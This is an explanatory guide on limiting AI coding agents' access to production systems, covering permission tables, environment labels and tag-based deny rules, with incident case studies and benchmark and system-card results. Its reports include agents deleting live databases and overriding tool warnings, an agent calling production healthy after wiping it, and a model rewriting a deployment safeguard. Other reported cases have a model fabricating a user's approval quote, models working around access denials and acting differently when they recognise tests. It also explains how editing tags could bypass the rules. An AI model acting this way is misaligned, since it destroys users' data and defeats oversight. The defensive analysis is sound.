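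Auto mode did far better than the human testers in the later experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of those it let through, so adding their approval to the classifier would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing. The experiment is stronger evidence because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

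Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if reviewing a change differs from clicking through prompts. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, but they show that people read plans.

### How many entries should require approval

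The earlier formula for expected loss can include the safeguard. If a check catches a share c of dangerous actions, the expected loss per action falls from E to E × (1 − c). For the payment account, E is £55. A check as weak as the testers' reduces it to about £48, one as good as the classifier reduces it to about £6, and barring the action reduces it to zero. Both catch rates come from coding commands, so they can only illustrate what might happen with refunds, but they show that a request for approval may reduce the loss only slightly.

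The shop should therefore require approval only for actions that are rare, harmful and necessary, and that the approver can judge. A manager can check a refund against a returned parcel but probably can't judge a command that rewrites network settings, so that request has to go to an engineer. Anthropic takes a similar approach with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Because users may not understand shell commands, it recommends that administrators set fixed boundaries rather than rely on users to approve exceptions.

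Frequent, low-risk actions belong under "act freely" or "act and report", with a classifier checking them where one is available. A contained environment makes it easier to let an agent act without asking first. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that limited where the agent could write and blocked its network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%.

Seven of the table's 28 entries require approval, which is a lot for a small shop. A private staging copy removes one. A single infrastructure proposal can cover both creating and changing servers, and a new e-mail template can be reviewed with the mailing that uses it. That leaves the staff four kinds of request to judge: a daily list of address corrections, an infrastructure change, a batch of refunds and a mailing.

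### What published guidance recommends

Under most official guidance from 2026, an agent's freedom depends on the action and its risk. The most detailed is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to classify each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval where an error would have serious consequences. Its examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network). Taken literally, the last example would require approval for every outside web page an agent opens, so the shop requires it only for addresses that aren't on its approved list.

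The agencies also want system designers or operators, and never the agent, to decide when approval is needed. They recommend testing in a sandbox before production and widening access in phases, but they don't set separate permissions for development, staging and production.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes a similar approach in its framework for agents. The framework relates risk to the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and to the agent's autonomy, and suggests limiting access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. In its summary of the framework, the software company LatticeFlow AI lists deletion, external communications and payments among the actions that need approval. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes one of the framework's case studies, in which the automation company Dayos rates every type of IT request by severity, reversibility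 and whether a person can feasibly oversee it. The five-country guidance does not include the feasibility of human oversight in its classification of actions, but the evidence on approval suggests that it should. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets rules for government bodies, asks them to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions.

Anthropic's playbook is unusual in setting an agent's autonomy by environment. The agent deploys freely in development, while in production it prepares a release for the release manager to authorise. The playbook's only guidance on staging is that it "sits somewhere in the middle". Each organisation therefore has to decide what the agent may do there, which depends on what staging shares with production.

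The five-country guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The shop's table allows refunds, mass mailings and changes to live orders if a person approves each one, but these tasks are hard to describe that way even with approval. A shop that followed the advice strictly would change those entries to "barred" and let its agent draft the refund list for an employee to enter by hand.

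## Labelling environments so that people and software can tell them apart

The shop's permission table works only if people and software can tell which row applies to a given system. They rely on labels, such as the system's cloud account, a server's name, a setting in a file or a tag on a database. Engineers misread such labels and deleted live data as a result long before AI agents existed.

### GitLab's deletion on the wrong server

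In January 2017 the code-hosting company GitLab ran its website on two database servers. The primary, db1.cluster.gitlab.com, handled every request, and the secondary, db2.cluster.gitlab.com, held a continuously updated copy in case the primary failed. On 31 January a surge in load interrupted the copying. To restart it, engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and recopy everything, but the copying program kept hanging without explanation. At about 23:30 an engineer tried wiping the directory again. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineer ran the command on the primary, believing it was the secondary. The command deleted about 300 GB of data before the engineer stopped it.

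GitLab's website was down for about 18 hours. The company permanently lost about six hours of database changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

The backups had failed too. A daily job should have copied the database to cloud storage, but its backup program was too old for the database, so the storage was empty. The job sent an e-mail when it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected it. GitLab hadn't switched on disk snapshots for its database servers, and its engineers had already wiped the secondary. They recovered the site from the staging database, which one of them had happened to refresh from production six hours earlier.

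Afterwards GitLab set out to change the prompt, the text a terminal shows before each command, so that engineers could see more easily which server and environment they were using. It preferred clearer prompts and faster recovery to blocking dangerous commands, since a safer delete command would guard against only one of many ways to lose data. A prompt that showed only the environment wouldn't have helped, because both servers belonged to production and the engineer needed to see which one was the primary. The shop should therefore label each system's role as well as its environment.

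### A missing record of what was live

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. In 2026 he lost its live course site while working with Claude Code. He managed the site with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of the systems it has created in a state file. The file works as a label because Terraform treats every system on the list as part of the project and will delete it on command.

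In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev describes starting a second project on a new laptop. Claude Code advised him to create a separate Terraform project for it, but he wanted to save money by sharing network equipment with the live site. The state file, Terraform's list of the resources it manages, was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, although Grigorev expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission checks, so the agent was already creating them when he stopped it.

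Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he brought over the real state file, and the agent unpacked it into the folder where it was working. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, instead of removing items one at a time. Grigorev agreed, unaware that the file now described the live site. The command deleted the site, its database and the backups attached to the database. His cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), still had a hidden copy but took 24 hours to make it available.

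Grigorev had distinguished the duplicates from production only in conversation. The command's target depended on the state file, so replacing the file changed what the same command would delete. Terraform can preview a deletion, and a preview would have listed the live database.

Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, where a new laptop can access it, and now runs destructive actions himself.

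### Settings files that pointed at production

Many programs learn which database to use from an environment variable, a named value they receive at startup. Programmers often keep these values in a text file called `.env` in the project folder. The variable usually has the same name in staging and production, such as DATABASE_URL, and only its value differs. A command that resets a test database can therefore look identical to one that resets the live database.

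Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes an agent that was asked to change one field in a database's schema (the definition of its tables) and deleted 87 tables because the `.env` file pointed at production. Madden says that the agent overrode the database tool's warnings with an option named in the warnings themselves. Madden works for Prisma, which makes database tools, and the article promotes a new version that removes such options. Prisma therefore has an interest in blaming older tools, but the wrong address in the file would have been dangerous with any tool that could delete tables.

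*How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, by the blogging software company Wisp, traces the loss of the company's production database to a `.env` file left over from an earlier debugging session. The file held a password with full rights over the live database, and an agent working in that folder picked it up. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a schema using a disposable "shadow" database, which the command erases and rebuilds. The agent gave the production address for both the database to inspect and the one to erase.

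The agent's notes show that it thought the check was read-only, and afterwards it reported that production was healthy. Seventy-two seconds after the command, the first customer to log in received a new account. The command referred to the address by the name PROD, so the agent had the correct label but misunderstood what the command would do. The AI Incident Database lists another case from July 2026 in which an agent made the same mistake on a personal project and erased 22 tables.

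### Labels from weakest to strongest

Software teams use five main kinds of label. The stronger ones are harder to change by accident, and software can check them before it acts.

| Label | Who can read it | Who can change it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or hostname | Anyone who sees the address or prompt | The system's administrators | Similar names, or an old name on a system with a new use |
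| `.env` file | Anyone with access to the project folder | Anyone who can edit the folder, usually including the agent | A leftover file, or a live address under a neutral name |
| Resource tag | Users who may view the resource, and the provider's access rules | Anyone with tagging rights | A missing, misspelt or outdated value |
| Namespace | Users of the same cluster | Cluster administrators | A command sent to the wrong default |
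| Separate account or project | Anyone signed in to it | The organisation's administrators | A password for the other account, or a service that both use |

**Names** cost nothing and appear in logs, prompts and error messages. But a server called `test-3` may be serving customers if a trial became permanent and nobody renamed the server. Software can sometimes check a name. In an example from AWS, a rule lets a team delete a message queue only if the queue's name begins with the team's name.

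Agents also need exact names in their instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 software-operations tasks, each worded in 32 ways. Some versions identified the target exactly, while others used phrases such as "the old one" that could refer to several objects. Vague targets were the main reason that agents changed the wrong object. The agents changed something they shouldn't have, or went further than necessary, in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. They worked in test containers without per-action approval, and a person reviewing each action might have caught some of these errors. The shop can avoid part of the problem by writing "delete the table `orders_test_14` in staging" instead of "delete the old test table".

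Environment variables are easier for programs to use than names, because a program can read one and refuse to continue if it is set to "production". But they describe only the settings a program received. If the variable is set to "staging" but the database address is for production, the program won't detect the mismatch unless it also checks the database.

**Resource tags** are key-value pairs, such as `environment: production`, that an administrator attaches to a server, database or other cloud resource. The provider stores them with the resource, so they don't depend on which laptop or folder an agent is using.

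In Google Cloud, allow and deny rules can use tags but not labels. Anyone with sufficient rights over a resource can add a label without defining it first. According to Google Cloud's *Tags overview*, an administrator must define a tag's key and permitted values in advance, which prevents anyone from attaching the misspelled `environment: prodution` by mistake. Resources also inherit tags from the folder or project that contains them. The shop should therefore use tags for access rules and labels for jobs such as sorting bills.

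**Namespaces** divide a cluster, a group of machines that runs containers under a shared control program such as Kubernetes. An administrator can give an agent rights in the staging namespace and none in the production one. If the agent has rights in both, a command that omits the namespace goes to the default one in its settings. Namespaces may also share a network, and they share machines, so a staging program that overloads a machine can slow down production.

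**Separate accounts or projects** are the strongest of the five labels. Every resource in AWS belongs to an account, so this label is never blank, and a password for one account gives no access to another unless somebody grants it. Google Cloud's *Naming Developer Environments* calls for complete isolation between environments and recommends a separate project for each. AWS's *ABAC for individual resources* presents tags as an addition to separate accounts when several teams share an account.

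Separate accounts take more work to set up and maintain. Grigorev told Rootly that if he had a team for each service, he would use different accounts for development and production, which would make his accident technically impossible. Working alone, he kept one account and relied on better backups. A small shop might also keep two test systems in one account, but its live orders justify the extra work of a second.

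### Turning a tag into a rule

An administrator can write a rule that allows or denies a request according to a tag. AWS's *Define permissions based on attributes with ABAC authorization* describes this method, attribute-based access control (ABAC), as setting permissions according to attributes, which AWS calls tags. In NIST's version of the model, as Ji and colleagues apply it to agents, a decision depends on the requester, the action, the object and the environment. An attribute-based permission can let an agent delete only the databases that carry a particular tag, whereas an ordinary permission might let it delete databases regardless of their tags.

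AWS writes such rules in a structured text format. This one, adapted from an example in AWS's *Control access to EC2 resources using resource tags*, stops an agent from deleting servers or databases tagged as production:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["ec2:TerminateInstances", "rds:DeleteDBInstance"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "production" }
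  }
}
```

The first action permanently deletes a server and the second deletes a database. The asterisk applies the rule to every server and database, and the condition limits it to those whose `environment` tag equals `production`.

Suppose the shop's agent asks AWS to delete the live order database. AWS checks the database's tags, finds `production` and refuses. It refuses even if another rule lets the agent delete databases, because in AWS an explicit denial overrides any permission. If the tag is `sandbox`, the condition is false and this rule has no effect, so whether the agent can delete the database depends on its other permissions.

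Some requests fall outside such rules. Not every AWS service supports tag conditions for every action, so the shop has to check each service it uses. Microsoft offers a similar rule for its Azure cloud that blocks deletion of databases tagged `environment: prod`, but it doesn't protect resources when somebody deletes the whole subscription that contains them. A rule that protects only a component also fails if somebody deletes the larger resource it belongs to.

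### Missing, stale and editable tags

The rule above fails when a tag is missing. AWS treats an "equals" condition as false if the tag doesn't exist, so the denial doesn't apply and an agent with general deletion rights can delete an untagged live database. A "not equals" condition is true when the tag is missing, so the shop can replace `StringEquals` with `StringNotEquals` and `production` with `sandbox` to make AWS deny deletion of any resource without a sandbox tag.

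| `environment` tag on the resource | Deny if production | Deny unless sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| `production` | Refused | Refused |
| `sandbox` | Allowed | Allowed |
| No tag | Allowed | Refused |
| `prod` or `Production` | Allowed | Refused |
| `sandbox`, but now live | Allowed | Allowed |

In this table, "allowed" applies only if the agent already has permission to delete. The providers' examples use different versions. Those from AWS and Microsoft deny deletion of resources marked as production, whereas a sample in Google Cloud's *Deny policies* prevents everyone except project administrators from deleting any project that lacks a test tag.

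The second version is safer because wrongly blocking a deletion costs far less than wrongly allowing one. If the agent can't delete an untagged test database, an engineer may spend ten minutes checking and tagging it, which costs perhaps £10. If it deletes the live orders, the shop loses £12,000 on the earlier figures, even with a working backup. Refusal is therefore cheaper whenever the chance that an untagged database is the live one exceeds 1 in 1,200. The shop would rarely be that sure a database isn't live, since an untagged system may just be older than the tagging policy, so it should treat anything unlabelled as production.

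If most of the shop's resources are untagged, this rule will cause many refusals, and staff may tag everything `sandbox` to avoid them. To prevent that, the shop should require a correct tag from the start. A sample policy from AWS blocks the launch of a server unless its tags have values, and AWS can also restrict `environment` to an approved list of values. Google Cloud can require tags on certain types of new resource. It also recommends attaching a safe default to the whole organisation, which every resource inherits unless an administrator overrides it. The shop could make `production` the default and override it only for sandboxes and staging.

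A stale tag is harder to catch because it looks valid. Google Cloud gives the example of a server that an administrator promotes from development to production. Developers can manage the server while it has the development tag, and they lose that access when the administrator replaces the tag. If the administrator forgets, the server serves customers while it still has the development tag. Only the second version of the deletion rule protects it in that case, and neither version protects a live server that still has a `sandbox` tag. Even if the administrator changes the tag promptly, the change usually takes up to two minutes to take effect and can take seven. The shop should therefore change the tag, wait for the change to take effect, and then send customers to the server.

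An agent that can edit tags can get around either rule by changing `production` to `sandbox` and then deleting the database. It could do this without meaning to evade the rule, for example if asked to "fix the tags so the clean-up job works". AWS warns that users who can change tags may be able to bypass tag-based restrictions, and advises administrators to consider explicitly denying that ability.

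AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* shows how to protect tags across many accounts. A service control policy limits what anyone in those accounts can do, even if their individual permissions allow more. Once a resource has the tag that access depends on, the example policy prevents everyone except an administrator from changing it. The policy has to block the command for creating tags as well as the one for removing them, because creating a tag can overwrite an old value. It doesn't require people to tag new resources, so the shop still needs a separate rule for that.

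According to Google Cloud's *Creating and managing tags*, anyone attaching a tag needs a particular role on both the tag value and the resource, so the shop can withhold that role from its agent. Google's App Hub, a service for registering applications, copies each application's environment and criticality to its resources as read-only tags. The shop could use these tags for the criticality half of its ratings, but App Hub has no equivalent tag for reversibility. The tags also don't reach some nested resources, such as the individual machines in a managed group, so a deletion rule that relied on them could miss a live server.

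### What a tag would have prevented

A rule against deleting resources tagged `production` might have saved Grigorev's database. `terraform destroy` sends the cloud provider a delete request for each resource, and AWS would have rejected the request for a database with that tag if the rule covered the login the agent was using. The rule would have made no difference if Grigorev had exempted his own administrator login and the agent had used it.

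The same rule wouldn't have saved the 87 tables, because the agent sent its commands directly to the database, which accepts a valid password without checking the cloud provider's tags. It also wouldn't have stopped GitLab's engineer, who deleted files from inside the server. Tag rules like this one protect the control plane, where people create and delete whole servers and databases. They don't restrict what somebody does inside a database after logging in. Some tools partly address this gap by storing an identity marker in the database and checking it before changing anything.

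A label can show a person or an agent which system they are about to change, but it can block an action only if software checks the label against a rule before carrying the action out. GitLab's two servers already had different names, and Wisp's agent used a variable called PROD. Both commands still ran because the login on GitLab's server and the password in Wisp's `.env` file gave full access to the live data.

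## Whether agents notice that they are in production

If no software checks an environment label before a command runs, the outcome depends on whether the agent recognizes which environment it is in. An agent may not realize that a system is live, as when PocketOS's agent deleted a production database while working on what Ji and colleagues describe as a staging task. An agent can also know that a system is live and carry on anyway.

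### Clues to the environment

An agent gets information about a system only from its instructions and the output of its tools, so it has to run a command to learn more.

The most direct clue to a database's environment is usually the connection string, the line a program uses to connect to the database. It contains an address, a port number, a user name and a database name. An address such as `staging-db.shop.example` seems to identify the environment, but many addresses are numbers such as `10.0.4.17`, which can't be matched to an environment without a list of the shop's servers. Engineers also reach live databases through tunnels, which forward traffic from a port on their laptop to a remote server. The connection string then contains `localhost`, the usual address of a harmless test database, even though every command goes to production.

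Hostnames also mislead agents, because the `hostname` command returns only the name of the machine it runs on. If that machine is a container, the name gives no information about the database the agent is connected to.

Tags are more reliable, but an agent that has logged in to the database has to query the cloud provider separately to read them, and needs permission to do so.

An agent can't reliably tell production from staging by the amount of data. A test database might hold 20 invented orders and the live one 400,000, but the online shop refills staging from live orders every night, so its two databases never differ by more than a day's orders. A small database may also be live, because a newly launched product may have only a dozen customers.

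Recent traffic is a better way to tell the shop's databases apart, because only the live one should receive new orders between refills. However, a load test can fill staging with new orders, and a live database can go for a while without any. Suppose orders arrive at random, on average 30 an hour by day and one an hour at night. The chance that the live database receives no orders in 20 minutes is e^(−λ), where λ is the number expected in that time. By day, λ is 10 and the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so a 20-minute gap is strong evidence that the database isn't live, but at night λ is 1/3 and the chance is 72%, so the same gap is very weak evidence.

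Several clues can also be wrong for the same reason. A copy of production has the same table names, customers and data volume as the original, so finding all three is little more evidence of being in production than finding one. A marker stored in the database to identify its environment is also copied with the data. When GitLab rebuilt its site from staging, such a marker would have identified the live database as staging until somebody corrected it.

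### How agents respond to descriptions of risk

In July 2026 Ji and colleagues published UnderspecBench, the benchmark behind their finding that vague targets lead agents to change the wrong object. Its 69 tasks are routine operations work, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each has its basis in a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction per task and produced the others by replacing parts of it. They varied three properties:

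- intent, in four levels: how clearly the user states the action
- target, in four levels: whether the instruction identifies one object or could refer to several
- blast radius, in two levels: whether the wording places the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task and 2,208 prompts in all. The researchers ran them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code and OpenCode harnesses, on Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode, and on DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode.

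A script compared the system's state before and after each run. It recorded whether the agent had carried out the user's intended action, whether it had changed a wrong object, and whether it had overreached by doing something broader or more destructive than necessary. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent carried out the intended action and made neither mistake. The last three columns below are shares of the runs in which the agent acted.

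| Property and change in wording | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: clear to vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Target: exact to ambiguous | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Blast radius: contained to shared or production | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

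Describing the target as shared or production made almost no difference to how often agents acted. The pooled figures give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, but the change was small in every pairing of model and harness. The largest fall was five percentage points, for Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode. The same model in Codex acted slightly more often when the target was described this way. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs.

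In the logs, when the target was unclear, agents picked a plausible object they found nearby instead of confirming which one the user meant. Instructions that were vague about intent did less harm, because agents could often recover if the instruction still identified a single object.

Even with exact targets, agents overreached in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, found a similar problem in everyday coding. They gave agents file-management jobs, such as moving a function from one file to another, and specified the relevant paths. In 8% to 24% of these runs, depending on the model, the open-source agents smolagents and OpenHands deleted at least one file they hadn't been asked to delete. The researchers attributed this to poor control of tools, not lack of knowledge. Combining guidelines with purpose-built tools reduced overall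 misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands.

How often agents overreached also depended on the kind of system. Ji and colleagues sorted their tasks into nine areas of operations work. In the seven where a task usually changes one bounded object, such as a branch or a build file, agents overreached in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. In the two that involve running services, they overreached in 59.8% of runs for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Tasks in those two areas often require an agent to edit a shared mechanism, such as routing or alerting, that affects more than the object the user named.

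The shop's control plane is such a mechanism. Assuming that the agent was equally likely to err on all six systems, the shop calculated that the control plane had the highest expected loss, at £104 per action. These results suggest that errors are more common there, so the difference in expected loss between the control plane and the other systems is probably larger than the shop calculated.

### Limits of UnderspecBench

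UnderspecBench varied only the wording of each task's instruction. The container held the same files and services whether or not the instruction mentioned production, so an agent that looked around would have found no further sign that the system was live. The benchmark therefore measures how agents respond to being told about the stakes, not whether they can detect production from an address, a tag or a stream of new orders.

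Agents may also respond to production more than the flat result suggests. They acted less often at the vaguer levels of intent, which included production-like cues as well as less context. A flat rate of action is also not always a fault, because a good agent should carry out a named change to a production system if the user clearly asks for it and has the authority to make it.

According to the abstract, 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The choice of denominator also changes how the models rank. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in the largest share of all runs because it acted in 83.0% of them, but when it acted, it was no more likely to overstep than the other models.

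Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, older models. Ji and colleagues treat the 77.2% as a trend rather than a precise estimate, because few tasks fall into that area.

### Destructive actions in simulated production

Developers report much lower failure rates for larger and newer models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's behaviour before release, describes a test of destructive actions. The model takes over a half-finished task in a simulated production setting. It is short of time, can't reach a person, and faces a problem that is hard to solve without side effects. Another AI model generates simulated results for its commands, so no real system is at risk.

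The model fails if it takes a destructive action beyond its authority. It also fails if it gives up without looking for a safe alternative, so it can't score well by refusing everything. To pass, it must investigate the problem and take only prudent steps to solve it.

Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and gave up too soon in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, compares this 0.8% total with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's text confirms both Mythos Preview rates and a significant improvement over all its earlier models, but it shows the earlier models' rates only in a chart, without figures. Each total includes both kinds of failure, so 25.0% is not the rate at which Opus 4.5 took destructive actions.

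Mythos Preview looks less safe in another test from the same card. Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping jobs. It cut each record off just before that action and had Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 choose the next step. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview chose a destructive step in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. These rates are high because every case starts at a point where a model had gone wrong. A model with a 0.3% rate in one test can still be dangerous in situations that have caused trouble before.

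Anthropic's later system cards no longer report this percentage. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, instead scores "reckless tool-use" in a broad audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions. The model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models did, but was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a step that needed human approval. These scores are useful for comparing models but can't be converted into an accident rate.

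OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test closer to UnderspecBench. Agents worked in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions telling the model when to pause for the user's approval.

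| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Overall rate | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

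For the shop, the payment figures are more worrying than the deletion figures. Even GPT-6 Astra with the policy made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, and the shop can't count on getting that money back.

Later models aren't always safer. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after internal tests showed that it acted without users' permission and misreported what it had done (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*).

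### Knowing and carrying on

Agents sometimes fail even when they have every sign that they are working on production. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra had 34 such cases and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy.

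The user had asked for the deployment but hadn't agreed to weaken the safeguard. More information about the environment wouldn't have helped, because the rule Astra changed was specifically about production.

Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive at the time, so labelling the environment more clearly would not correct this kind of failure.

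### Whether the results conflict

The low rates from developers and the high rates from UnderspecBench are compatible, because the tests use different models, pose different difficulties and count different things.

Differences between the models account for part of the gap. Haiku 4.5 belongs to the same generation as Opus 4.5, which failed a quarter of Anthropic's runs. Mythos Preview is much newer and more capable, so a small, cheap model may not behave like it.

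The two tests are also difficult for different reasons. Anthropic's test gives the model a clear task and a tempting but destructive shortcut. UnderspecBench often leaves the target unclear, so the agent may do harm by guessing, even with no temptation to break a rule. A model could learn to resist shortcuts and still delete the wrong table when a user asks it to remove "the old one".

The measured rates depend just as much on what each test counts. UnderspecBench counts any change to a wrong object and any unnecessarily broad command, even if the damage is slight. In OpenAI's office test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 2.9% for destructive actions alone but 18.8% for all unwanted outcomes. Running Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra on UnderspecBench would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the models.

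The developers' tests may also make their models look safer than they are, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. Anthropic reports that when outside testers asked Mythos Preview to tell real sessions from imitations, it was right 78% of the time. Recognising a test can also make a model more reckless. Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions in a simulated incident only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

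Even the best result leaves a real risk. If the shop's agent met one situation a day as tempting as those in Anthropic's test, and took a destructive action 0.3% of the time, the chance of at least one such action in a year would be

1 − 0.997³⁶⁵ ≈ 67%.

Most agents probably meet such situations less often, but a company that runs hundreds of agents could meet many in a day.

### A check before a destructive command

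An agent can reduce the risk by checking its target immediately before it deletes, overwrites or resets anything. The shop could put this procedure in its agent's instructions:

1. Write down the environment and the exact objects that the user named. If the user's words fit more than one object, ask which one they mean.
2. Identify the system over the connection that the command will use. Query the database for its name and server address, or the cloud provider for the account number and tags.
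3. Look the system up in the shop's register of environments, which the agent can read but not edit. Treat a system that isn't there as production.
4. Preview the command, or count and list what it would change. Stop if the result differs from what the user named.
5. Find the latest backup, and report its age and whether the command would delete it too.
6. If everything matches and the permission table allows the action, run the narrowest command that does the job. Otherwise, stop and ask.

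The check uses the live connection because a settings file may point somewhere else. The agent should also run the command right after the preview, because the target can change between the two, as it did when Grigorev's agent replaced the state file.

The shop should specify which commands trigger the check, because an agent that mistakes a destructive command for a harmless one, as Wisp's did, will see no reason to check.

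An agent should also stop when a system denies it access. OpenAI tested models on office tasks, starting each run just after the model had hit a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the cases were low-stakes, but an agent that behaves the same way could treat being denied access to a production database as a fault to fix.

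Some evidence suggests that making a model stop and think helps. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers adjusted patterns of activity inside Mythos Preview. Strengthening patterns linked to caution or perfectionism made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. Strengthening those linked to feeling relaxed had the opposite effect. The experiments support pausing more than any particular procedure, since they didn't test a written checklist.

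An agent can also complete a check dishonestly. Anthropic reports an internal case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. The deletion would have freed computing power for the user's experiment. The shop's approvals should therefore come through a channel the agent can't write to.

### Asking and guessing

UnderspecBench also recorded how often agents stopped to ask a question. The fourth column below covers only runs in which the agent took an action, and gives the share of those in which it changed a wrong object or overreached. The other columns are shares of all runs.

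| Model and harness | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, if it acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

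Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, and they recommend that harnesses include a dedicated tool for it.

Yet the extra questions didn't reduce mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, while its safe successes fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. A question protects the user only in a run that would otherwise have gone wrong. When an agent didn't act, the benchmark classified its final message, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done after getting an answer.

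Agents asked the user questions more often as the target became less clear, but the stakes had little effect. In Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 asked in 42.0% of runs with a contained target and in 47.1% of runs with a shared or production one. Ji and colleagues explain that an ambiguous target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of two branches the user means. When a request is dangerous but clear, the agent has no missing fact to ask about.

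Organisations can fill that gap with a rule that lists the actions an agent must ask about first. One such rule, the confirmation policy in OpenAI's office test, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Explicit limits also helped in another test in the same card, where the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

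Asking for permission also works only if the agent waits for an answer. In those exercises, Astra often tried to get the user's permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). The shop should tell its agent that silence or an automatic reply means no.

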